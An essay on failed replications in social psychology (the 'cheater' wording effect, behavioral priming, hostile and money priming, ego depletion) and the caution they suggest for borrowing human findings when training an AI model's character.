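# Failed replications in social psychology as a caution for designing AI character

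## From a finding about people to a choice about an AI system

Social psychology is the study of how other people and the immediate situation affect what a person thinks and does. After about 2011, psychologists began to repeat many of the field's best-known experiments with much larger samples, and several famous effects shrank to almost nothing or disappeared. The people who decide how an AI system should behave and describe itself often borrow ideas from human psychology, and some of those ideas rest on findings that later failed to replicate.

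One inference of this kind is that, because people act in line with how others describe them, a model that its developers describe as honest will act honestly. The claim about people sounds like common sense, and some published research seems to support it. In *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater*, Bryan, Adams and Monin gave people a chance to claim money they had not won. In one experiment, a student approached 53 people on the Stanford campus and told half of them that the study was about how common "cheating is" and the other half that it was about how common "cheaters are". Each person thought of a number from 1 to 10 and then learned that an even number would earn $5. Most people asked for a number pick an odd one, so most had a reason to lie. Of the 27 people who heard "cheating", 14 claimed an even number, compared with 6 of the 26 who heard "cheaters". In two online experiments,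 with 79 and 99 participants, people tossed a coin ten times in private and earned a dollar for each head they reported. Those whose instructions included "Please don't cheat" reported more heads than chance would give, but those who read "Please don't be a cheater" did not.

Getting from there to a decision about an AI system takes four links:

1. Someone published a study that reports the effect.
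2. The effect is real in people.
3. Whatever causes it in people is also present in the model.
4. The training choice therefore has the expected result.

Each link can fail while the other three look sound. Publication is the easiest to check, but even there people can remember a broader claim than the study tested. Bryan and colleagues, for example, changed one word in a request and never described anyone as honest.

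Bryan and colleagues attribute their result to people's desire to keep seeing themselves as good and honest, which the word "cheater" threatens. They contrast this with a simpler "self-perception" account, in which people hear a noun, see themselves that way and behave to match. If that account were complete, talk of cheaters should increase cheating. The everyday inference that people described as X will do X is therefore close to the explanation that Bryan and colleagues argue against. A model with strong associations between words, but nothing that works like a wish for a good self-image, might respond to "don't be a cheater" quite differently from people, or not at all.

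Even a shared cause would not settle what a given training procedure does. In *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces the document setting out the intended values of its Claude models, Anthropic concedes that the models' outputs "might not always adhere" to that document.

### Finding out whether the human effect is real

Even when an effect exists, its size often determines whether anyone should build on it. The usual measure of effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) translates d into the odds of telling two groups apart. With no effect, both percentages in this table would be 50.

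| d | Share of the untreated group that scores below the average treated person | Chance that a random treated person outscores a random untreated one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 76% |

Coe borrows an example from the statistician Jacob Cohen, in which the difference in height between 14-year-old and 18-year-old girls is about d = 0.5, large enough to see. One estimate that Coe cites puts the gain in achievement test scores from a year of primary schooling at d = 1.0. Nobody watching two groups would notice a difference of 0.1, but Coe points out that even a gain that small can be worth having if it is cheap and reaches everyone.

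In the largest of the cheating experiments, the "cheat" group reported 6.22 heads on average and the "cheater" group 5.23, a d of 0.71. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How subtle linguistic cues prevent unethical behaviors*, repeated that experiment online in Japan and analyzed data from 768 people. Their averages were 5.22 and 4.86. They found the effect again, but at d = 0.22 it was less than a third of its original size. In Coe's terms, the chance that a random person from the "cheat" group reports more heads than one from the "cheater" group falls from about 69% to about 56%.

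The most likely reason for the drop, and the one Guo and colleagues give, is the small size of the original study. Statistical power is the chance that a study gets a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. By convention, a result is significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Guo and colleagues calculated that even if the original effect size was right, the experiment needed 174 people to have 95% power, and it had only 99. For their own study, they assumed that the true effect was half the published one, which meant they needed 681 people. If the true effect is as small as the one they then measured, a study of 99 people had about a one in six chance of detecting it. When a study that small does detect such an effect, it has almost certainly overstated it, because only an unusually large difference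 would count as significant.

Guo and colleagues also preregistered their study, recording their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collected any data. Researchers who do this cannot quietly change the hypothesis to suit the results, or try ten analyses and report only the one that worked. The study was a registered report, which means reviewers accepted the plan before the results existed.

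A close replication, often called a direct replication, repeats a study with a procedure as similar as possible to the original. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* adds that the statistical analysis should stay the same too. The Japanese coin-toss experiment is a close replication, apart from the translation. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. FORRT, a network of researchers that teaches open-science methods, says conceptual replications aim to improve understanding of the underlying phenomenon. They can do this well, but they are a poor check on whether the original result was a fluke, because anyone can blame a failure on the new procedure.

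In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run the same preregistered procedure and pool all their results. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* describes one such project, which analyzed data from every team that followed the protocol and met criteria set in advance. This rule is important because it prevents laboratories from withholding disappointing results.

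The cheating study has replicated fairly well. FORRT's *When cheating would make you a cheater* lists two successful replications, the Japanese one and a set of five experiments by Savir and Gamliel (2018) that together showed a small effect. A related finding has replicated less well. Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) reported that survey questions about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout in two American state elections. *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* puts the original gain at 11 to 14 percentage points, which would be a very large effect for a change of wording, and contrasts it with a much larger field experiment. According to the political scientists Huber and Fang, two large field replications found no effect.

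The original researchers disputed this. In *Psychologically authentic versus inauthentic replication attempts*, Bryan, Walton and Dweck replied that one such attempt, by Gerber and colleagues, only superficially resembled their study and had not created the psychological context in which the effect could plausibly appear. They may be right, and "as nearly the same as possible" does leave room for argument. But if the effect needs such particular conditions to show up in voters, it is a weak basis for a general rule about people, let alone one about software.

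In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, with samples large enough that a typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10, or from roughly d = 0.5 to d = 0.2 by Coe's conversion formula. Tyner and colleagues note that some decline was inevitable because they repeated only positive results. The papers also came from many fields besides social psychology, so the replication rate is weak evidence about any single finding. Still, someone who knows only that a study exists should not put the odds that it will replicate much above even.

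A finding can also pass a weaker test and still fail to replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which summarizes the same program, separates replicability from reproducibility and robustness. Researchers test reproducibility by running the same analysis on the same data, and robustness by running other reasonable analyses on the same data. The program's researchers checked 143 papers for reproducibility, and 74% came out at least approximately as published. That is reassuring about the calculations, but only new data can reveal that a result depended on a lucky sample.

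### Two meanings of "priming"

Psychologists use "priming" for two claims with very different replication records, and people can easily carry the confusion between them into discussions of AI. In semantic priming, which is well established, people recognize a word faster after seeing a related one. For example, people who have just seen "doctor" recognize "nurse" more quickly than an unrelated word. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025), a registered report with 25,163 participants, found the effect across 19 languages, though its size varied by language.

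Behavioral priming, or social priming, is the claim that brief, unnoticed exposure to an idea changes what a person later does. In its most famous example, people walk more slowly after reading words that Americans associate with old age. Scientific American's *What’s Next for Psychology’s Embattled Field of Social Priming* describes how researchers in the 1980s and 1990s extended the idea from recognizing words to attitudes and conduct, and how dozens of attempts to verify the results then failed. Evidence that reading "doctor" helps people recognize "nurse" faster does not support the claim about walking speed. People who work with language models constantly see nearby words influence later ones, which probably makes the stronger claim feel more familiar than it should.

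### How a model gets a character

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, developers run it on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and gradually adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. This doesn't give the model a single character, because the text includes the words of both good people and swindlers, and the model can continue either.

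Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of material, such as examples of good answers or judgments about which of two answers is better. It turns the text predictor into an assistant by changing the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation.

Text can also steer a model without any training. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Writing "You are scrupulously honest" at the top may well change the output, but this context-window effect leaves the weights unchanged and ends when the sentence is gone. "Describing a model as honest" could therefore mean adding a line to a prompt or doing a round of training, and a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

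Character training is a form of fine-tuning meant to give a model stable traits, values and ways of describing itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains how the company did this for its Claude 3 models. Researchers wrote a list of traits as first-person statements, one of which includes the words "I believe it's important to always strive to tell the truth". The model generated a range of user messages relevant to a trait. It was then shown the traits, wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fit the traits. The researchers used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies, and so to shift Claude's behavior toward the listed traits. They closely checked how each trait changed the results.

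Replies that fit the trait score higher, and training makes such replies more common. This does not require the model to want to live up to a description. A model trained this way may become more truthful, but that would not be evidence that the human finding holds or that the same cause is at work in the model. The improvement may also be partial, for instance limited to questions like the ones used in training.

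Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built the first open version of the method. They fine-tuned three models with publicly available weights on 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They report clear changes in character, measured by the models' revealed preferences, with little or no loss of general ability. They also found the training more effective than system prompts or activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. That a model can be trained to take on a malevolent persona again suggests that the method doesn't depend on a desire to think well of oneself.

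### Why designers look to human psychology

There are still decent reasons to consult psychology. Language models learn from human writing, and what they produce is full of human concepts and patterns of reasoning. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" for its model partly because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. It adds that some human-like qualities may be desirable in themselves.

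Designers also have few earlier systems to consult when they decide how a conversational system should take an insult, admit a mistake or answer a question about what it is. They can, however, draw on a long history of thought about people. Anthropic began its account of character training with the people we find "genuinely admirable", while noting that AI models are not people.

These are good reasons to search psychology for hypotheses, but they aren't evidence that a particular finding is true of people, and they are only partial evidence that it carries over to a model. A model trained on human text can probably write convincingly about someone who would hate to be a cheater. Only experiments on the model can show whether anything in it has the same effect as that dislike when the model has a chance to cheat.

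## Behavioral priming: the experiments and their replications

The experiments on behavioral priming came with a theory that made their surprising results seem reasonable. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, set it out at length before describing the study in which students walked more slowly after reading words about old age. The theory has several steps between reading a word and acting, and some have much better evidence than others.

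### From a word to an action

The process starts when a cue activates a concept. Someone who has just read "wrinkle" and "bingo" is more likely to think of old age, even if nobody mentions it. That concept then activates related ones, such as slowness, which is part of the American stereotype of old people. These steps resemble semantic priming, and few psychologists would dispute them.

Next, the idea of slowness has to make the person slow. Bargh and colleagues rely on William James's 1890 principle of ideomotor action, which holds that merely thinking about an act makes a person more likely to perform it. They extend the principle to perception, arguing that people use some of the same mental representations to recognize a kind of behavior in others and to produce it themselves, so a cue that prepares them for one also prepares them for the other. Psychologists call this the perception-behavior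 link. Finally, the person doesn't notice the influence and so does nothing to correct for it.

"Unnoticed" here means that, according to the theory, participants don't notice any connection between the words and what they do next. The term can mislead because the words themselves are in plain view in most of these experiments.

There was little evidence for the link to behavior in 1996. Bargh and colleagues cite an experiment by Carver and colleagues (1983) in which people gave longer electric shocks to a supposed learner after seeing hostile words too briefly to notice them. But Bargh and colleagues concede that, by their own criteria, no earlier research had shown a direct, automatic effect on behavior. That evidence had to come from their three new experiments.

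Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, later questioned the theory as well as the results. Some neuroscientists think many parts of the brain process a word's meaning only if the word stands out and the person attends to it. The theme of old age did not stand out in the sentences, and nobody asked the students to attend to it. Old age also relates to walking only indirectly, through the idea of slowness.

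### Old-age words and walking speed

In one of the 1996 experiments, people who had worked with words about rudeness interrupted the experimenter sooner and more often than people who had worked with words about politeness. In another, subliminal cues to the stereotype of African Americans led participants to react with more hostility to an annoying request.

The walking experiment became much more famous. Students rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and half of them were given sets that included words related to old age. As each student left, someone in the hallway secretly timed the walk with a stopwatch. Bargh and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a 2026 critical history of the finding, reports effect sizes of d = 1.04 and d = 0.79.

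These are very large effects for a few words in a language exercise. The larger one about equals the gain in test scores that Coe's source attributes to a year of primary schooling. But with 15 students in each group, the researchers had little chance of detecting anything smaller. If the true effect were d = 0.42, each experiment would have had about a 20% chance of a significant result, and the chance of both being significant would have been about 4%.

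Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students. They timed the walk with two infrared sensors hidden in the hallway instead of a stopwatch, over the same 9.75 meters as in the original. The sentence tasks came in sealed envelopes so that the experimenters wouldn't know who had the old-age words. Students who read those words took 6.27 seconds on average to walk the distance, and the others took 6.39. The difference was far from significant, and its direction was opposite to the original result.

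Doyen and colleagues then wondered whether the experimenters in 1996 had unintentionally influenced the result. The person timing the walks did not know which words a student had read, but the paper did not report whether the experimenter who handed out the sentences knew. For a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues recruited 10 experimenters and 50 new participants. They spent an hour persuading half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed people up. The first person each experimenter tested was an actor who behaved as that experimenter had been led to expect. This time the experimenters could see which words each participant had. They also timed the walks by hand, because Doyen and colleagues had told them that the infrared sensors were unreliable.

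| What experimenters expected of people who read old-age words | Timing method | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Infrared sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors showed that the old-age words slowed people only when the experimenter expected them to. Experimenters who expected the words to make people walk faster recorded that effect with their stopwatches, even though it had not happened.

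Expectations alone can't explain the results of this experiment, since people did not speed up for the experimenters who expected speed. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the expectations both mattered. However, even people who read neutral words took half a second longer with the experimenters who expected slowness, which is more than the 0.43-second difference between the two word groups. The experiment was small, with five experimenters and 25 participants in each expectation group. It is good evidence that an experimenter can help produce the effect, but it can't establish that this happened in 1996.

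In a blog post that he later took down, Bargh said that the experimenter in his original study did not know the hypothesis or which words each student had been given. If he was right, the experimenter's expectations probably don't explain his result, but his account doesn't explain why Doyen and colleagues' larger first experiment found no effect.

Bargh also suggested that the Belgian version had made the theme too obvious by putting an old-age word in all 30 items. Some evidence supports this. When Doyen and colleagues asked participants to choose among four pictures of social groups, those who had read the old-age words picked the old person more often than chance would predict. But 96% of all participants saw no connection between the sentences and their walking. Bargh also argued that Belgian students might not associate age with slowness. Doyen and colleagues had surveyed 80 people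 to find words that Belgians connect with old age, which partly answers the objection. In the 1996 paper, Bargh and his colleagues never measured whether their own students made the association. According to Replication Index, the Brussels team later ran another replication to address Bargh's criticisms, and it also failed.

FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 1996 work, by Doyen and colleagues and by Pashler and colleagues (2011), and classifies both as failures. Few people had recognized the earlier warnings. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared the same two conditions and found effects of only d = 0.25 and d = 0.29, neither of them significant. But their paper focused on a different result, that participants walked faster after judging one particular old person, a former Dutch queen. Several later papers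 likewise reported that priming worked for some people or in some conditions, while the basic comparison showed only a weak effect. However, Replication Index counts a 2011 study by N. Wyer, with d = 0.70 for walking speed, as a robust replication.

### Kahneman's letter and what followed

The psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman described many priming studies in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In 2012, he wrote an open letter to priming researchers, warning of a "train wreck looming" and calling their field a "poster child" for doubts about whether psychology could be trusted (quoted in Sherman and Rivers, *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, 2021).

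Kahneman proposed that the leading priming researchers collaborate on rigorous replications of their own effects to show that they held up. This would have been inexpensive, since the experiment needs little more than students, word lists and a hallway, and Replication Index calculates that 400 participants would have given about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.40. The collaboration never happened. When a journalist asked Bargh why he did not run the study again with better safeguards, he answered, "I don't think anyone would believe me." He also said he would not ask graduate students who were worried about finding jobs to work on stigmatized research.

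Bargh had reason to worry about how critics would receive a positive result from his own laboratory, but preregistration and independent teams are meant to address that problem. Ap Dijksterhuis, another prominent priming researcher, agreed to such a test and volunteered a finding he had published with Ad van Knippenberg in 1998. They had asked some people to imagine life as a professor and others as a soccer hooligan, then gave everyone a trivia test. The professor group did 13% better.

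O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting test in *Registered Replication Report*. Dijksterhuis helped develop the procedure and reviewed the trivia questions. Before the project began, he and two colleagues reran the original experiment twice. They found a difference of only 2% to 3% overall, and it came entirely from men, who showed gains of 9.3% and 7.6%. O'Donnell and colleagues therefore planned to examine men and women separately.

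In the new study, participants spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan. Then they answered 30 general-knowledge questions, supposedly for a different student's project. A computer assigned the writing task, so the experimenter did not know who had which task. Forty laboratories collected data, and 23 met the requirement of at least 25 men and 25 women in each condition. Among the 4,493 participants in those 23, those who wrote about a professor outscored those who wrote about a hooligan by 0.14 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer for every 24 people. The effect was no larger in men than in women.

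This result is hard to explain away because five minutes of writing about life as a professor is a much stronger cue than a few scattered words, and the original researcher had approved the procedure. If the effect depends on some other condition, he apparently did not know what it was.

### Hostile sentences and pictures of money

In an earlier experiment, Srull and Wyer (1979) tested whether activating a concept changes how people judge someone else. Participants unscrambled sentences, either mostly hostile ones such as "break his nose" or mostly neutral ones. They then read about a man named Donald, whose conduct could be taken as hostile or merely firm. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. Bargh and colleagues built on this line of research when they argued that activating a concept should also change behavior.

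The original experiment divided 96 people among 24 combinations of conditions, four to each. In *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) focused on the comparison that had produced the 3-point difference, which was based on 16 people. The original statistics may also have contained an error. In a similar study from 1980, the standard deviations were about six times as large, which would make the same difference in ratings much less impressive.

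For the replication, 22 laboratories tested 5,610 people. Each person unscrambled 30 sentences, of which either 24 or 6 described hostile acts. The character was renamed Ronald, because by then "Donald" might have made people think of Donald Trump. Those who unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16), which is less than a thirtieth of the original difference.

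The interval just excludes zero, so someone determined to count the result as a success could do so. The same participants also rated some ambiguous acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house, and those ratings again differed by 0.08 points, but in the opposite direction. When McCarthy and colleagues added four laboratories with smaller samples, both differences were statistically significant and still in opposite directions. With this many participants, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant.

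Robert Wyer advised on the procedure, as Dijksterhuis had for the professor study, but he was concerned that the setting might be too distracting. The original participants had worked in a laboratory in groups of four to eight, while the new ones sat in lecture halls with a packet of other tasks, including a replication of a study about the Ten Commandments and cheating.

McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues tested that objection in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021). They moved the experiment back into laboratories and strengthened the contrast between conditions, with 24 of the 30 sentences hostile in one and none in the other. Each of the 29 laboratories ran a close replication with the 2018 materials and a conceptual replication. For the latter, each team wrote its own sentences and stories and first tested them on people from the local participant pool,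 in case a standard set had meant different things in different places.

The close replication, with 2,123 people, gave d = 0.09, and the conceptual replication, with 2,579, gave d = 0.05. Neither effect was significant. A small true effect remains possible, but a laboratory would need nearly 4,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.09. McCarthy and colleagues recommend that researchers stop spending resources on methods like these.

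*Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) summarizes the original claim about money priming. Vohs, Mead and Goode (2006) reported that people worked harder on difficult problems and became less willing to help others after seeing images of money or doing tasks that subtly brought it to mind. A very large multi-lab project later failed to reproduce money priming. In a review of this literature that Shanks and Vadillo cite, 62% of studies without preregistration reported positive results, compared with 11% of preregistered ones.

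In one study of a fund-raising call center, employees who saw a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30% more money. Other researchers used such findings to recommend that written materials for employees include a photograph that suggests good job performance. Shanks and Vadillo looked at 13 field tests of this kind of priming, which together had only 683 participants, and concluded that the evidence did not establish any effect in the workplace.

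### Seventy close replications

For *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected every close replication they could find, to address the possible objection that critics had chosen a few vulnerable experiments. They found 70 replications, covering 49 original findings. They included only replications that named the experiment being repeated and had an outcome that went beyond semantic priming.

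The original studies had 63 participants on average and the replications had 434. Of the 70 replications, 66 (94%) found a smaller effect than the original, and only 12 (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction. All 49 original papers had reported their effects as significant, but when Mac Giolla and colleagues recalculated the statistics, eight fell just short of the conventional threshold.

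Of the factors measured, the strongest predictor of a successful replication was whether the team included an original author. Twelve of the 18 replications with an original author succeeded, and the average effect across all 18 was d = 0.40. None of the 52 replications by fully independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was d = 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.03 to 0.03.

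Zero successes out of 52 is about what should happen if none of the effects exist, though it may look suspiciously perfect. Chance alone would then produce one or two significant results in the original direction on average, and none at all about a quarter of the time. If each replication had even a 10% chance of success, the probability of 52 failures in a row would be about 1 in 240. The exact count depends on what qualifies as a close replication. For instance, a count of zero means that N. Wyer's 2011 result was not included as an independent success. But adding a few such results would not move the average far from zero.

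One explanation for the failed replications is that priming takes expertise that the original researchers have and others lack. Mac Giolla and colleagues find this unconvincing, since more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications. Dijksterhuis and Wyer also had every opportunity to share what they knew with the teams that repeated their studies.

Others argue that priming depends on an unknown condition that independent teams fail to meet. This could explain any single failure. But if some laboratories had met the condition and others had not, the independent teams' results should have varied more than chance would produce, and they did not. All 52 teams would have had to miss the condition. Until someone specifies it, no failed replication can count against the theory.

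Bias fits the pattern better. Eleven of the 12 successful replications were not preregistered, although the link with preregistration disappeared in a second analysis that accounted for multiple replications of the same finding. The successes also tended to be smaller, with a median of 60 participants compared with 132 for the failures, even though a real effect should be easier to find in a larger sample. This doesn't prove that any particular researcher did anything wrong. Bias can occur without dishonesty, as when Doyen and colleagues' experimenters followed a strict script and still recorded what they expected to see.

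The 35 findings that independent teams tested were not a random sample, and skeptics may have picked the ones they trusted least. A large 2023 meta-analysis of the published studies concluded that priming is real. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept that they have not disproved every priming effect, but they conclude that the burden of proof now lies with those who believe in priming, who will need successful replications by independent teams to meet it.

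### Whether "social priming" is the right category

Sherman and Rivers think critics define "social priming" wrongly. They point out that the idea that old people walk slowly isn't especially social, yet critics exclude many tasks that social psychologists invented to study prejudice and stereotypes. Those tasks give reliable results. They don't think "behavioral priming" is a better name, because pressing a key is also behavior, and in some of the disputed studies, such as Srull and Wyer's, people only circled numbers on a scale.

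In their view, the disputed studies share a design. Nearly all are between-subjects experiments, in which each person gets one kind of cue, so differences between people, such as how fast they normally walk, make any effect harder to see. The reliable tasks mostly use within-subjects designs, in which each person responds to every kind of cue, often over hundreds of trials, and so serves as their own comparison. All 29 priming effects in the relevant chapter of Kahneman's book came from between-subjects experiments.

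To show how much the number of trials matters, Sherman and Rivers reanalyzed data from four reliable tasks using only each person's first trial. The differences were still in the expected direction, but only one was significant, and only barely. They then estimated how many participants each design would need for 80% power.

| Task | Participants needed, within-subjects | Participants needed, between-subjects |
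|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters is a word | 17 | 602 |
| Name the ink color of a printed word (Stroop task) | 21 | 404 |
| Judge whether an object is a gun or a tool | 67 | 102 |
| Judge whether a blurred face looks threatening | 74 | 792 |

Low power is a good explanation of why the early experiments were so unreliable, and Sherman and Rivers are right that it was a problem throughout psychology. By 2017, Kahneman had come to see it as the main problem. But it can't explain why the large replications failed. The smallest of the four effects in the first-trial analyses was about d = 0.18, and a study the size of O'Donnell and colleagues' would almost certainly have detected an effect that small.

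Sherman and Rivers don't claim that bigger samples would reproduce all the disputed effects. They cite a study of 455 people that failed to reproduce an effect of religious words on decisions in an economic game, and nine experiments with 1,325 people that found no sign that romantic cues change how people spend money. They consider the walking study unsettled, because even the combined data from several experiments would amount to only one adequately powered test. They write that the effect must, at best, be substantially smaller than Bargh and colleagues reported.

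Sherman and Rivers's reliable tasks also provide little evidence about the claim that made behavioral priming famous. The psychologist David Shanks argued in 2017 that the difference between the two designs "sheds minimal light on the priming controversy", and the tasks may explain why. In most of them, a person sees a cue and chooses between two keys within a fraction of a second. The students in the walking study had to finish a set of sentences, get up and leave the room before anyone timed them, and the words then had to change how they walked, a lifelong habit. Sherman and Rivers note that every theory of priming predicts a weaker effect as the gap between cue and response grows.

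## Ego depletion, moral reminders and signing first

Developers want an AI system to be honest and to keep to its standards under pressure, and social psychology once seemed to offer simple advice on both. Research on ego depletion suggested that self-control runs down with use. Studies of cheating suggested that people are more honest after recalling the Ten Commandments, or when they sign a form before filling it in. A designer who believed these findings might expect a model that has refused several improper requests to give in to the next one, and might put a moral reminder at the start of every task. All three findings did badly in larger tests, though the evidence for ego depletion is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

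### Cookies, radishes and the two-task experiment

Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice introduced ego depletion in a 1998 paper. In its best-known experiment, 67 hungry students came into a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some could eat the cookies, while others had to resist them and eat radishes. A third group saw no food. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. The figures were impossible to trace this way, and the researchers measured how long people kept trying. The students who ate radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the cookie group and 21 for the group that saw no food.

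The explanation was that resisting the cookies had used up some of a limited supply of mental energy. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) recall that the name "ego depletion" was a homage to Freud, who also thought that the self consists partly of energy. The theory was surprising because it was so broad. Cookies have nothing to do with geometry, so if resisting cookies makes people give up sooner on geometry, all acts of self-control presumably draw on the same supply.

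Most later studies kept this two-task design. One group first does a task that requires self-control while another does an easier version, and then both groups do a second task that requires self-control. If the first group does worse on the second task, researchers call the difference ego depletion. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of more than 600 independent studies of the effect and more than 2,000 researchers.

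In 2010, Hagger and colleagues combined 198 comparisons from this literature and found an average effect of d = 0.62. At that size, a random person from the comparison group would outperform a random depleted person about 67% of the time. But *Cognitive Reserve?* notes that they did not report testing for publication bias. When Carter and McCullough obtained the data and corrected for bias, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. These corrections rest on disputed assumptions, so the best way to settle the question was to collect new data.

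### Three multi-lab tests

Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested the ego-depletion effect in 23 laboratories in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. In the first task, people looked for the letter "e" in words, and the depletion group had to follow more demanding rules about when to respond. Everyone then did a second task that required ignoring distracting information. Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* reports that 22 of the 23 research teams predicted at least a small effect, but the measured effect was d = 0.04.

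Dang and colleagues then tried a different pair of tasks, which had produced a sizable effect (about 0.48) in a preregistered study from 2017. Participants named the ink colors of 256 words. In the depletion group, three-quarters of the words clashed with their ink, such as "BLUE" in red, while in the comparison group every word matched. Participants then did the antisaccade task, in which a sign flashes on one side of the screen and a letter appears for a tenth of a second on the other. To identify the letter, people have to resist looking at the flash. All 12 laboratories had experience with ego-depletion research.

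*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) was the largest test. Kathleen Vohs had written about the theory with Baumeister for years. Experts on depletion proposed tasks that they thought captured the idea well, and the participating laboratories rated how effective and practical those tasks would be. The project did not copy any single study. Vohs made videos to train the experimenters, and outside analysts ran the planned tests before she and Schmeichel saw any data.

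Each of the 36 laboratories used one of two procedures. In one, everyone crossed out every "e" on a page of text. The depletion group then got new rules that depended on the neighboring letters, so they had to break the habit they had just formed. Both groups then tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace, much as in the 1998 study. In the other procedure, people wrote a story about a recent trip, and the depletion group had to avoid words containing an "a" or an "n". Both groups then estimated quantities that few people know, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

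| Published | Laboratories | People | Demanding first task | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | Respond to "e" under restrictive rules | 0.04 | -0.07 to 0.15 |
| 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | Name ink colors that clash with the words | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| 2021 | 36 | 3,531 (2,463 analyzed) | Cross out "e" under new rules, or write without "a" and "n" | 0.06 | -0.02 to 0.14 |

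The 12-laboratory result is statistically significant, and it stayed significant when Dang and colleagues removed 340 people who might have been guessing. But the effect is so small that, by their calculation, a study would need 1,571 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 1998 study had 67 students, far too few to detect an effect that small reliably.

Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of their participants under rules they had set in advance, mostly because people made too many errors, weren't native speakers or used their phones. Without exclusions, the effect was d = 0.08 and statistically significant. The exclusions therefore determine whether the study counts as a success or a failure, but they barely change the estimated size of the effect.

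They also compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of an effect around d = 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 estimates. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect. With everyone included, the data were about equally likely under both hypotheses. The first result is moderate evidence against an effect of 0.30, but much weaker evidence against one of 0.08. The results of all three projects are compatible with a very small effect, but not with one close to 0.62.

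In the figure-tracing task, the depletion group gave up about 27 seconds sooner, after about 16 and a half minutes on average. In 1998, the gap was more than 10 minutes. The new study used a different first task, which may explain part of the drop, and it stopped everyone at 20 minutes, which could have hidden some of the difference between groups. Neither seems likely to account for a drop that large.

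### Baumeister's defense

Baumeister gives a very different account in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*. He says that he suggested several procedures for the 2016 project, but the organizers rejected them all because they wanted something simple, fast and computerized. He then passed along a task that a colleague had come across and that he knew nothing about. The organizers adopted it, but in his view they used a stripped-down version. According to Discover, Hagger and Chatzisarantis said that they chose the tasks on Baumeister's recommendation. Both accounts have him passing the task along, but they differ on whether he endorsed it.

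His more important argument is that a replication can fail without counting against the hypothesis. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, call this an operational failure, as distinct from a true failure to replicate. Suppose an experiment is meant to test whether sadness makes people worse at math, but the people who were supposed to feel sad feel no worse than anyone else. If both groups then do equally well, the experiment has not tested the hypothesis. In the same way, an experiment that never tires anyone out can't show that depletion has no effect.

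There is some evidence for this interpretation. Junhua Dang reanalyzed the 2016 data and found that people did worse on the second task to the extent that the first had worked, which was slight. In the 36-laboratory study, the effect was larger among people who said the first task had tired them. But nobody was randomly assigned to feel tired, and those who found the first task exhausting may have been short of sleep or bad at such tasks. Either could have hurt their performance on the second task without any depletion.

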